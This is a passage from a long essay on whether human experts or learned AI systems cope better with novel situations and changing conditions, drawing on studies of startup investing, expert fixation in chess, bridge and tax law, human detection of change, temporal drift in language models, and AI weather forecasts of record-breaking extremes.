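People can also try something without believing, against the evidence, that it will work. Suppose an inventor thinks a design has a 5% chance of working, a test costs $1,000, and success would be worth $100,000. The test is worth running because 5% of $100,000 is $5,000, which is more than the test costs. A program whose estimates matched its data exactly would recommend it too. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's readiness to act on it, which makes it hard to distinguish a sensible gamble from a firm conviction.

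Airbnb's founders also had evidence, although the column claims there was none. Strangers had been trading on eBay with the help of ratings since the 1990s, and members of Couchsurfing had been staying in each other's homes for free since 2004. In 2007, in a small first test, three visitors to a design conference in San Francisco paid to sleep on air mattresses in the founders' flat. Investors who dismissed the company may have misread the existing evidence, in which case someone who read it better could have corrected them.

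### Contrarians who failed

Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example of flight "opportunistically". They also concede that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are delusions and which are merely ahead of the evidence. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use such beliefs to predict the future.

Suppose that 10,000 founders start companies that, based on past data, each have a 1% chance of success. If that estimate is right, about 100 will succeed. Each of the 100 can truthfully say that experts dismissed the idea, the figures were against it and persistence paid off. Their biographies would read the same whether they had seen something that wasn't in the data or had been lucky. To tell foresight from luck, we would need to know about the other 9,900. If founders with a certain kind of theory succeeded 5% of the time, that would be evidence of foresight.

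Langley was a scientist who believed that people could fly and ran experiments for years, but he failed to achieve human flight. A contrarian belief and experiments were therefore not enough. The Wrights also needed a better understanding of control and better measurements, and nobody could have known beforehand that they would get them.

Randomised trials avoid the problem of selection because researchers follow everyone who takes part. *Theory-Based Decisions*, an introduction to research on this approach to business, reports that such trials, including large replications, support teaching entrepreneurs to form and test theories. The trials provide stronger evidence than biographies do that the method helps. However, comparing trained entrepreneurs with others cannot show that people do better than machines. The need for training also suggests that the ability does not come easily, and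 the introduction says that imagining a future through causal logic "may be an infrequent activity".

### Investors, judges and start-ups

The column in Communications of the ACM cites two studies of start-ups, whose backers make money mainly from a few enormous successes. Bonelli (2023), in *Data-driven Investors*, studied venture capital firms that began using machine learning and other data technologies to choose investments. In an interview with HEC Paris, where he did the research, he explained that he measured how much a start-up resembled earlier ones by comparing the text of their business descriptions. His measures of major success included going public and producing a highly cited patent, according to a summary from Bocconi University.

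After adopting these tools, the firms invested more in businesses like those others had already tried. Within that group, they became better at avoiding failures. But they became less likely to choose the rare start-ups that achieved major success. Bonelli argues that the tools caused these effects, based on changes in how much firms automated their screening that were plausibly unrelated to the quality of the available start-ups.

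This result supports part of the argument, because past data helped investors choose among familiar businesses but did not help them find breakthroughs. It does not show that the tools judged unusual start-ups worse than people did. For example, a tool could improve a fund's choices among familiar businesses without affecting its judgement of novel ones.

| Invented figures | Familiar | Novel | Failures | Major successes |
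|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50 investments, 40% fail, 1% are major successes | 50 investments, 60% fail, 4% are major successes | 50 | 2.5 |
| After the tool | 80 investments, 30% fail, 1% are major successes | 20 investments, 60% fail, 4% are major successes | 36 | 1.6 |

The fund has fewer failures and fewer major successes. It is as good at choosing novel start-ups as before, but it chooses fewer of them. Whether the tool was a mistake depends on how much a major success is worth. The fund could correct the imbalance by reserving half its money for novel start-ups.

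Other research on data and venture capital is more favourable to machines. In a study summarised by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), data tools widened investors' search, at least geographically, by leading them to regions that venture capital had mostly neglected. After the first such investment in a region, venture activity there rose by roughly 10 to 30%. Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments* describes Diag Davenport's work on start-ups that went through leading training programmes between 2009 and 2016. He found that investors often backed start-ups whose failure an algorithm could have predicted. So people who rely on their own judgement also miss patterns in past data.

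The second study, Gius's *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (2025), examined venture competitions, where judges evaluate start-ups. According to the column, disagreement among the judges was the best predictor of a start-up's eventual value and success. The column concludes that disagreement is useful and that AI captures it badly.

A program given only average scores would miss the judges' disagreement. If four judges give one start-up 6, 6, 6 and 6 and another 10, 10, 2 and 2, both average 6. But a program given all the scores can measure their spread and learn from earlier competitions that a wide spread is a good sign. Gius's finding is itself a pattern in past data. It also doesn't show that any particular judge had foresight, since when judges were divided over a successful start-up, some of them must have been wrong. The disagreement did come from people, and a program may not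 be able to replace that. But the sociologist James Evans reports in the 2026 debate that some recent language models, trained to reach correct answers, generate opposing arguments as they work, and do so more on harder problems.

### Whether a theory comes from old experience

In the same debate, Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan gives Felin and Holweg the familiar reply that people also learn only from past experience. The history of flight partly supports him. The Wrights' ideas about control came from watching birds, and their measurements came from experiments they had already done. Lakhani adds that most innovation combines existing knowledge in new ways, which a program can do faster than a person.

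Felin answers that combination explains too little. There are over 75 million ways to choose five components from a hundred, and most would be useless. Something has to single out the few worth trying, and he thinks a theory does this. It also identifies components that nobody had thought of as components. He argues that a program can only select among combinations based on which components have gone together before.

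The first part of this answer is persuasive. A theory can achieve things that a collection of observations cannot, even if every idea in it came from experience, as in the rescue with the ladder belt. But Felin must also claim that no learned system can acquire something that achieves the same things, and Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models does not support that claim.

The evidence on current language models is mixed. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, cites several studies in which they produced less novel ideas than people did. Csaszar cites his own finding that experienced investors rated a language model's business plans above those entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. But high ratings from investors are weak evidence of foresight, since several investors turned down Airbnb in its early days.

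*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* disputes the claim that programs cannot hold contrarian beliefs. In the review's example, a language model told to act as a creative scientist wrote a defence of the idea that a table might be conscious. This shows that a model can be prompted to produce arguments for something its data do not favour, but not that it can identify which unpopular ideas will turn out to be true. The review's better argument is that an experiment is a sequence of actions, so a program that can learn which word should come next might also learn which action should come next. The review concedes that a model unable to act on its environment cannot create new knowledge about it.

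That concession applies equally to people. LeConte had a theory about flight, but he drew his conclusion from birds that anyone could have counted, much as a program draws on a fixed set of records. The Wrights could change the shape of a wing and see what happened. Much of the contrast that Felin and Holweg draw between people and machines is therefore between learners that only receive data and learners that can choose what to try. The two contrasts were easy to confuse because most people can try things and the language models of early 2024 mostly could not.

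Felin has since restated his position more strongly. His original paper with Holweg allowed in a footnote that future systems might replicate the reasoning it describes, but in the 2026 debate he argues that AI "cannot do strategy". He points to a real version of the 1633 thought experiment, in which researchers at the University of Zurich trained language models on texts from before fixed dates, some ending before 1913 and others as late as 1946. He says these models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time and can offer nothing useful about the future. But he gives no scores for their predictions and does not compare them with what people predicted in 1913, which would be a good test of his claim.

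Sako later argues that strategists first have to decide which problem to solve, and that many of their tasks are hard for a program to learn because nobody knows which actions lead to the desired result. She relies less than before on claims about what programs can never do. She allows that full automation may become possible and asks whether people should want it.

### Machines that make their own data

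Game-playing programs showed years ago that a learned system does not have to depend on a record of what people have done. AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. It then played against itself to learn which moves and positions led to wins. During a match, it used both kinds of knowledge to decide which lines of play to explore.

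In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. From its data on human play, AlphaGo estimated the chance that a person would have played there at about one in 10,000, but its search rated the move as good. The case also bears on Felin's question about combinations, because a Go player often has more than 200 legal moves and AlphaGo had learned which few were worth considering.

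Its successor AlphaZero used no human games. It started from the rules and random play, learned by playing against itself, and beat leading programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Every game it learned from was in the past, but AlphaZero had produced those games by experimenting, as the Wrights produced data in their wind tunnel.

The comparison between AlphaZero and the founders of Airbnb is limited because AlphaZero knew the rules exactly, could easily play millions of games and always found out who had won. The founders could not practise on that scale by starting companies. Csaszar thinks the lack of a clear measure of success is the main obstacle to training computer programs in business strategy, and wants researchers to build such measures.

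Mathematics has a clear measure of success but no fixed list of moves. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web reports that the collection includes a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). It also reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

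Where Lean has accepted a proof, the conclusion almost certainly follows from the premises. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that nobody had proved it before. For the other manuscripts, they also have to check the reasoning, which they had hardly had time to begin by 7 October.

A recent claim in biology shows why it matters what information a program received. In September 2026, Reuters published *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, and the New York Times followed with *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, some of the apparent discovery may already have been in the model's input. The enzyme system could still be real, because the dispute is about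 who discovered what.

### New discoveries in an unchanged world

If even a few of the new theorems are both correct and original, a learned system can do more than restate what people have already written. But a statement that follows from a set of axioms today will still follow from them in 2050, however much the world changes. Proving a new theorem is therefore closer to handling a new kind of case than to handling a new rule, and it is weak evidence that the same model could predict what will happen in a hospital after a new disease arrives.

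The most famous human cases have the same weakness. Air supported a wing in 1903 just as it would have in 1803, and the earth was already going round the sun before Galileo argued that it did. In both cases, people discovered a stable relation that others had missed. This took great skill, but they did not have to predict a world in which the old relations no longer held.

Airbnb is a closer example because travellers' behaviour did change, but its founders helped to cause that change. They could try a rating system, see whether strangers trusted it, and alter it if they did not. This gave the founders information and influence that other forecasters lacked. A hotel manager in 2008 who had to predict next year's bookings from past ones had a harder task, with or without a computer.

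## Experiments on people when the rules change

The founders of Airbnb could influence the behaviour they were trying to predict, but most people facing a change can only notice it and adjust. To study how well people do this, psychologists let them master a task, or recruit people who already have, and then change the task.

### Bridge with altered rules

Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under new rules. Bridge begins with bidding, followed by thirteen rounds called tricks, and the winner of each trick plays first in the next. Some of the changes were superficial, such as invented names for the suits, while others altered the structure of the game. Sternberg has described a version in which whoever played the lowest card went first in the next trick, whereas Jennifer Wiley, in *Expertise as mental set* (1998), describes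 a change to the bidding.

The change of lead might hurt experts because they plan a whole hand around who will have the lead at each point. Under the new rule, a low card that used to be a harmless discard could take the lead and wreck the plan. A novice who plays one trick at a time plans less, so the change would disrupt less of their play.

The superficial changes harmed the novices' play more than the experts', while the structural changes harmed the experts' play more. However, *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) points out that the experts still beat the novices at the altered game. In an invented example, experts who fall from 80 points to 65 lose three times as much as novices who fall from 50 to 45, but are still 20 points ahead. A hospital choosing who should treat patients after a change needs to compare how well people perform after it, rather than how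 much their performance has dropped.

Bilalić and colleagues also object that bridge with new rules is a new game, at which bridge experts are not experts. That is a fair criticism of the slogan that experts are inflexible. It matters less to whether past learning helps in a changed world, because a doctor facing a new disease also has a new task, usually without being told that anything has changed.

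### An exception to a tax rule

*Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991) compared students on an introductory tax course with experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. Participants read a decided case and then worked on a new problem. For some, the case was analogous, so they could apply its reasoning to the problem. The relevant law disqualified certain business deductions that are normally allowed.

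In the first experiment, reading the analogous case helped students and practitioners a little, and about equally. In two further experiments, the researchers tried to increase the benefit by getting participants to process the case more usefully or by giving them several cases. This helped the students but made the practitioners do worse overall, because it harmed the performance of the more experienced ones. They had applied the general rule so often that it had become automatic, and the extra help seems to have brought that rule to mind and made the exception harder to apply. The less experienced practitioners benefited, as the researchers had expected.

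Expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the new information correctly only when something reminded them of the old rule. The first experiment, which had no such reminder, found no such difference. These reminders might be common outside the laboratory, since a memo announcing an exception normally begins by restating the rule. Later writers have oversimplified this result. *Expertise as mental set*, for example, reports simply that the experts did worse.

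Even a change in how information is presented can hurt experts' performance more than beginners'. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the visible signs, or from a list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even though it was accurate. The experienced doctors apparently had a routine for picking out the relevant signs when they looked at skin, and a list that mixed in irrelevant ones disrupted it.

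Other evidence against experts is weaker. Hecht and Proffitt (1995) reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted glass. Two years later, a more carefully controlled study by Vasta and colleagues found that people with experience handling liquids were better at it.

### Chess players and the familiar mate

Bilalić and two colleagues, who criticised the bridge experiment, wanted to test experts on problems within their expertise. In their first experiment, they showed strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. The players could use the smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence that every good player knows, or a less familiar sequence that gave checkmate in three moves. All the players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter.

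| Players | Number tested | Found the three-move mate | Share that other experts predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | Not reported |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 86% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 74% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 59% |

The players who failed then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate. All of them now found the three-move mate. They had known enough to find it before, but the familiar answer had kept them from seeing it. Masters facing the original position did about as well as club players rated some 600 points lower who faced the altered one. Normally, a player rated that much lower has almost no chance of beating the stronger player.

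The mistake made no difference to the result for these players, because mate in five wins as surely as mate in three. In a second experiment, players were asked to find the best move in positions where the familiar move gave an advantage but a less familiar one gave a greater advantage. Over four such problems, international masters and grandmasters found the better move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%.

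A third experiment comes closer to concept drift. Twelve specialists in one opening looked at three positions. In the first, a well-known plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, as the specialists all knew. In the third, the bishop was still on the bad square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters realised this, but none of the seven other players did. They had learned that the plan fails with the bishop on that square, which is true only while the knight is on its usual square.

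Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tracked chess players' eye movements in *Why good thoughts block better ones*. Players who had found one solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the features that mattered for the first. They believed what they reported, so asking experts whether they have considered alternatives is a poor check. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by the same researchers, reports that the effect persists even when the first solution no longer works. Players who started with the altered position solved it in 37 seconds. Players of similar strength who had first seen the version with the smothered mate took 78 seconds, despite having had more time to study the pieces.

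A few minutes' practice can be enough to cause this kind of fixation. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in a magazine article also called *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, describe puzzles that Abraham Luchins set in 1942. People had to measure out 100 units of water using jugs that held 21, 127 and 3. They could do this by filling the largest jug, then pouring from it to fill the middle-sized jug once and the smallest twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After five puzzles of this form, Luchins gave them jugs of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20. The old method works, but over 80% missed the simpler 23 − 3. He then gave them jugs of 28, 76 and 3 and asked for 25. Here the old method gives 42, and only 28 − 3 works. Of those who had practised the old method, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a later control group without that practice.

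In chess, however, the most expert players were the least fixated, while in the tax experiments the most experienced practitioners did worst. This is probably because grandmasters have seen both the usual and the unusual mate many times, so both come to mind, whereas the practitioners had applied the general rule for years and had just read about the exception. If so, the length of someone's experience matters less than whether it included exceptions.

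### Noticing a change

People have to notice a change before they can adapt to it, and strong expectations can stop them from noticing it. Bruner and Postman (1949) showed playing cards briefly to participants. Some cards had their colours reversed, such as a black three of hearts. Even when participants saw this card for a full second, they often reported it as the ordinary red three.

Cade Massey and George Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied changes that people can detect only from how often each outcome occurs. Participants saw a series of red and blue balls, drawn at first from a mostly red source. At any point, the source might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had already happened. They knew the chance of a switch and the proportions of colours in both sources, so the researchers could compare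 each estimate with the correct probability from Bayes' theorem.

The correct answer depends heavily on the chance of a switch and the mix of colours in each source. Suppose the chance of a switch before each draw is 2%, the red source is 60% red and the blue source is 60% blue. If the first ball is blue, the odds of a switch are (0.02/0.98) × (0.6/0.4), which gives a probability of 3%. If instead the chance of a switch is 20% and the sources are 90% red and 90% blue, the odds are (0.2/0.8) × (0.9/0.1), and the probability is 69%.

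Massey and Wu's participants took some account of how often switches happened and how informative the balls were, but not enough. They reacted too strongly when switches were rare and the balls were weak evidence, and too weakly when switches were common and the balls were strong evidence. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, because people concentrate on the signal and pay too little attention to the system that produced it. A doctor who did the same would suspect a new disease after one odd week in a quiet year, but would be slow to accept one during an epidemic with reliable tests.

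Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) found the same pattern when people had to forecast demand for a product. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) confirmed part of it in a simpler setting where nothing changes. Participants concluded too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. People do respond to signs of change, but they respond worst in the conditions where a good response would be most valuable, so the claim that they are generally good at sensing change needs qualifying.

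### How far to move after a surprise

Once someone suspects a change, the next problem is how much of the old estimate to give up. Psychologists often describe this with a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (observation − old estimate).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a clinic has averaged 100 patients a day over the past nine days, with a standard deviation of 20 from day to day, and today 160 arrive.

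| Learning rate | Estimate after today | Days to close 90% of the gap if the average really is 160 now | Typical error from noise if nothing ever changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 106 | 22 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 4 | 11.5 |

A low rate is better in a stable world and a high one after a change, which is the same trade-off as in choosing how many records to average. But people need not use one rate all the time. If nothing has changed, today is one of ten equally good observations, so α should be 1/10. If the average changed this morning, the previous nine days are irrelevant and α should be 1. Someone who gives a change the probability Ω should use

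α = Ω + (1 − Ω) × 1/10.

The probability that a change has happened, Ω, depends on how surprising the observation is and how often changes happen. Suppose that after a change, any average from 0 to 300 is equally likely. If changes happen on one day in ten, Ω is about 53% after 160 arrivals, so α is 0.58 and the estimate rises to 135. If they happen on only one day in a hundred, Ω is about 9%, so α is 0.18 and the estimate rises to 111. An observation of 110 arrivals would barely move the estimate in either case.

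In an experiment by Matthew Nassar and colleagues (2010), participants predicted the next number in a noisy sequence whose average sometimes jumped. Their learning rates rose sharply after large errors and fell again as evidence about the new average built up, much as they should according to the formula. But individuals differed widely. Some changed their estimates a great deal after almost every number, while others held on to them too long.

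Timothy Behrens and colleagues (2007) had volunteers choose repeatedly between a blue and a green option. In a stable period, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile period, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but the more often correct colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. People's choices implied a higher learning rate in the volatile period, so they had learned something about how changeable the task was as well as about the colours.

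A learner can mistake noise for change, since both make observations more scattered. Piray and Daw (2024) varied the two separately in two large experiments. On average, people raised their learning rates when the underlying value moved around more and lowered them when the observations were noisier. So people do seem able to tell noise from change, and the evidence for this does not depend on the small samples of the early studies.

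These tasks make adaptation easier than it usually is. Only one quantity could change, it was shown on the screen, and the correct answer appeared seconds after each guess. In a hospital, the change may affect something that nobody records, and the outcome may take months to appear. Participants also had no reputation or years of training based on the old average. The experiments show that people can relearn from a handful of observations when they know what to watch, but not how long it takes them to find that out.

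### Predicting beyond the familiar range

Sometimes the relation stays the same but the new cases lie outside the range the learner has seen. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) taught people to predict one quantity from another, with feedback, using only values from the middle of the scale. They then tested the same people on higher and lower values without feedback. The true relation was a straight line for some people and a curve for others.

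Most participants extrapolated well beyond the answer they had learned for the nearest trained value, so they were not just recalling the most similar past case. They were quite accurate when the relation was a straight line, but when it was a curve, their predictions lay too close to a straight line. DeLosh and colleagues proposed that people recall the trained cases nearest the edge of the trained range and continue the slope between them.

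In an invented example, the true relation is y = x²/10 and training stops at x = 70. The learner remembers that 60 goes with 360 and 70 with 490, which gives a slope of 13. Continuing that slope to x = 100 gives 490 + 30 × 13 = 880. The true value is 1,000, so the straight line is wrong, but it is much closer than repeating the nearest remembered answer, 490.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) showed how strong this inductive bias is by having each person in a chain learn a relation from the previous person's answers. After a few people, the answers usually formed a rising straight line, whatever relation the chain had started with, even a random one.

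The bias leads to large errors when growth is exponential. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans underestimated how fast coronavirus cases were growing because they thought of the growth as roughly linear. Correcting the mistake increased their support for social distancing. If cases double every three days, they rise from 100 to 200 to 400 in six days. Someone who continues the latest slope expects 1,000 cases nine days later, but there will be 3,200.

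However, people can abandon their default of straight lines. Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2017) asked people to continue the patterns in graphs, and they readily continued waves and combinations of waves with trends. These participants may have seemed less attached to straight lines than those in 1997 because seeing a whole graph is easier than remembering pairs of numbers one at a time. In both experiments, people's success depended on whether the true relation was one they found natural, which they could not have learned from the training data, however carefully they studied it.

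### Can training reduce the cost of expertise?

The Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki (1986) distinguished two kinds of expert. A routine expert carries out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. An adaptive expert also understands why the procedures work, and can therefore modify them or invent new ones when conditions change. Their example of routine experts was skilled abacus users, who calculate very fast but often cannot explain the steps. On this view, the bridge and tax results reflect how people usually train, and better training could reduce the drop in experts' performance when the rules change.

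The claim fits what researchers know about practice. Larrick and Feiler report that repeating a task under the same conditions brings smaller and smaller gains, and that people need varied and harder tasks to keep improving. For example, ten thousand hours of elementary medical cases do not prepare a doctor for difficult ones.

Barnett and Koslowski (2002) gave restaurant managers and business consultants unfamiliar problems about running restaurants. The consultants did better, although they had no experience in the restaurant trade. They reasoned more about causes, which Barnett and Koslowski attributed to the variety of businesses the consultants had advised. But consulting firms also select people who are good at reasoning about unfamiliar problems, so selection may explain part of the difference.

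Controlled comparisons of training methods avoid this difficulty. Mylopoulos and Woods (2014) taught medical students to diagnose a set of conditions, in some cases with an explanation of how each condition produces its symptoms. The explanation made no difference when students diagnosed the conditions they had studied. However, it helped them learn new, related material, which an ordinary examination would not have measured.

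Keith and Frese (2008) combined 24 studies of error management training, in which trainees explore a task and are told to expect mistakes and learn from them. These trainees outperformed others by only 0.2 standard deviations on tasks like those in training, but by 0.8 on tasks that needed a different method. An advantage of 0.8 would put the average trainee ahead of almost four fifths of the comparison group.

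That is good evidence that training can prepare people for change. But it comes mostly from beginners who spent a few hours learning a task such as a computer program, and who had no old habits to overcome. The people who lost most in the bridge and tax experiments had practised for years. The same training may not have helped the most experienced tax practitioners, whose reasoning got worse when they were given extra cases designed to improve it.

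## Experiments on learned systems under new conditions

Researchers can choose every record used to train a learned system, leave out a particular kind of case, and then test the system on that kind. They can also train many copies of one design on data from different years and compare them. Psychologists cannot control what an accountant or a chess player saw before an experiment.

### Text from different years

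Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, used this method to measure how language models age. They took three large collections of web text, the longest running from 2013 to 2025, and trained a separate model on each year of each collection. Every model had 411 million weights and was trained on about 8 billion tokens. These models are tiny by current standards, but the models within each collection differed only in the year of their text.

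The researchers scored each model by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Text from some years is harder to predict than text from others, so they compared each model with the one trained on the test year itself:

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t for the model trained on year s. Suppose the model trained on 2014 has a loss of 3.3 on text from 2020, and the model trained on 2020 has a loss of 3.1. The excess loss is 0.2, which means that the older model typically gives the right token about 18% less probability.

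In all three collections, excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the gap between training and test years widened. It grew faster when the test text was written after the training year than when it was written before, so a model trained on an early year generally did worse on late text than a model trained on the late year did on early text. This is probably because text from 2020 still discusses 2014, while text from 2014 contains nothing about the pandemic. People mostly use a model on text written after its training data, so the harder direction is the one that matters in practice.

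Some of this drift comes from how the text was produced and collected. All three collections derive from Common Crawl, a web archive that began covering many more sites in 2017, and the mix of topics changed most sharply that year. Text that looks machine-written also became much more common after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. A model trained on these collections would become outdated even if the events people write about had stayed the same.

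Larger models can also score differently on old and new material, but they do not always do worse on the new. Thomas and colleagues asked two versions of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from 2026, questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, and the models were more accurate on the later articles. On a second task, identifying which paper a scientist was citing at a given point in a text, they were less accurate for more recent papers. The dates are those of the test material and the models did not change, so neither result shows a model getting worse with age. The later papers may have posed harder problems.

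Researchers tested 19 smaller models on 12 collections of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and rating the severity of software flaws, and compared several ways of predicting a model's next score. Recent scores predicted the next score best, whether scores were rising or falling.

| Prediction of the next score | Average error, year by year | Average error, month by month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
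| Straight line through past scores | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Latest score | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Chronos-2, a learned forecasting program | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

The usual practice of averaging all test questions, whatever their date, did worst. In one task, sorting scientific papers by subject, it ranked the same Llama model first in all 11 years, although a Qwen model was best in 10 of them. Over a year, even assuming no change worked better than extending the past trend in a straight line.

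Recent training data usually helped too. When the researchers could use only a fixed number of labelled software flaws, a model trained on the latest year's examples was 2.6 points more accurate on the next year's than one trained on a sample from all earlier years. But when they trained models on general web text, dropping everything more than five years old did not clearly help the models predict scientific papers from arXiv, an online archive. How much past data was worth keeping therefore depended on the subject, as we would expect from the mathematics of drift.

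### Extrapolating the model itself

If a model's weights change each time engineers retrain it, perhaps the changes form a trend that one could continue. Suppose one weight is 2.0 in January's model and 2.3 in February's. Continuing the trend would give 2.6 in March, before any March data exist. Applied to every weight at once, the rule is

future weights = latest weights + α × (latest weights − previous weights),

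where α sets how far ahead to go.

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried this on models with up to 770 million weights. The tasks included summarising news, sorting academic papers and identifying land use from satellite images. They also tried averaging old and new models, and shrinking the latest model's weights slightly towards zero, which makes its predictions less confident. No method consistently did better than using the latest model unchanged. Shrinking the weights helped on two language tasks but not on the others, and continuing the trend did worse than the latest model.

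To find out why, the researchers chose α using data from the future. The best value kept changing and was sometimes negative, which meant moving the weights backwards. One difficulty is that very different sets of weights can produce exactly the same predictions, so a path through the weights need not correspond to any trend in the world. Starting each month's training from the previous month's model made the path smoother and improved the results, but not enough.

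These experiments rule out a particular shortcut, but they do not cover a program that reads about current events and reasons about what may happen next. If the changes followed a repeating pattern, De Silva and colleagues' prospective learners did perform better with the date as an input. Madaan and colleagues conclude that better methods will need explicit assumptions about how the world changes, though those assumptions would themselves need the kind of justification Hume asked for.

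A model's design also affects how quickly it loses accuracy. Holzinger and Colletti compared many designs on school portraits from 1905 to 2013, online reviews and scientific papers. The designs that were most accurate on their own period lost accuracy fastest afterwards, because they relied on the small, telling details that change most over time, which in portraits probably include hairstyles and clothes. Models built on a frozen network already trained on other, more varied data started out less accurate but declined more gradually. Someone who picks a model by its accuracy on last year's data may therefore pick one that will soon be worse than its rivals.

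### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather is a good subject for testing extrapolation because events break records while the laws of physics stay the same. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. They can be compared with traditional forecasting programs, which perform well without relying on examples in the same way. These programs solve physical equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move.

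Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI weather model could forecast storms stronger than any it had learned from. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example. To imitate such events, the researchers removed strong storms from some of the training data. They trained five versions of FourCastNet, a model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and then uses each prediction to make the next. One version learned from all the data from 1979 to 2015. Another learned from the same data without any sample that contained a tropical cyclone of Category 3, 4 or 5, the strongest classes. Other versions lacked these storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific.

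Sun and colleagues then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The version trained only on weaker storms failed to forecast them. The versions trained without strong storms from one ocean basin could forecast them everywhere, including in that basin, so the model had learned something from strong Pacific storms that applied in the Atlantic.

All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so an engineer who checked only average accuracy would not have noticed that one of them could not forecast the most dangerous storms.

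A real storm in April 2024 provided a less controlled test. About 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, averaged over a square with sides of 100 km. The highest figure for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast a peak of over 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted the storm's timing and location but put the rainfall below 33 mm.

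The researchers found no evidence that the two successes were extrapolation. The training data contained many storms elsewhere in the northern hemisphere with the same structure and as much rain. The models could have learned from those storms, a process the researchers call translocation. They supported this explanation by examining which regions influenced the forecast and by retraining existing models on altered data. They lacked the resources to train GraphCast from scratch without the distant storms, so the evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment.

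A case can therefore be new in one place but familiar elsewhere, which widens the range of changes that a learned system can handle. For example, a disease that is new to a hospital in Norway may be common in Brazil. A program's training records from both countries would include cases of it, whereas a doctor who had worked only in Norway would never have seen one. This advantage disappears if the disease is new everywhere.

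### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

One storm or one model may be unusual, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared forecasts of many records. They divided the world's land into small squares and counted an observation as a record if it was more extreme than anything seen in that square in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can produce thousands of records.

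The comparison was between three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and HRES, the most detailed physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every forecast range, particularly over the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an observation exceeded the old record, as if the forecasts were capped near the old maximum. HRES had much less of this bias. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

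However, mild forecasts do not necessarily mean that a model cannot extrapolate. Suppose the record for a town is 40°C, and tomorrow there is a 30% chance of 42°C and a 70% chance of 36°C. Engineers trained these AI models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does so is the average:

0.3 × 42 + 0.7 × 36 = 37.8°C.

Even a model that got the probabilities exactly right would never forecast a record here. On days when the record was broken, its error would be 4.2 degrees. A careless forecaster who said 42°C every day would have no error on those days. Judging forecasts only on days when something extreme happened therefore rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and ran other checks, including one restricted to occasions when both kinds of model had forecast a record, but HRES still performed better.

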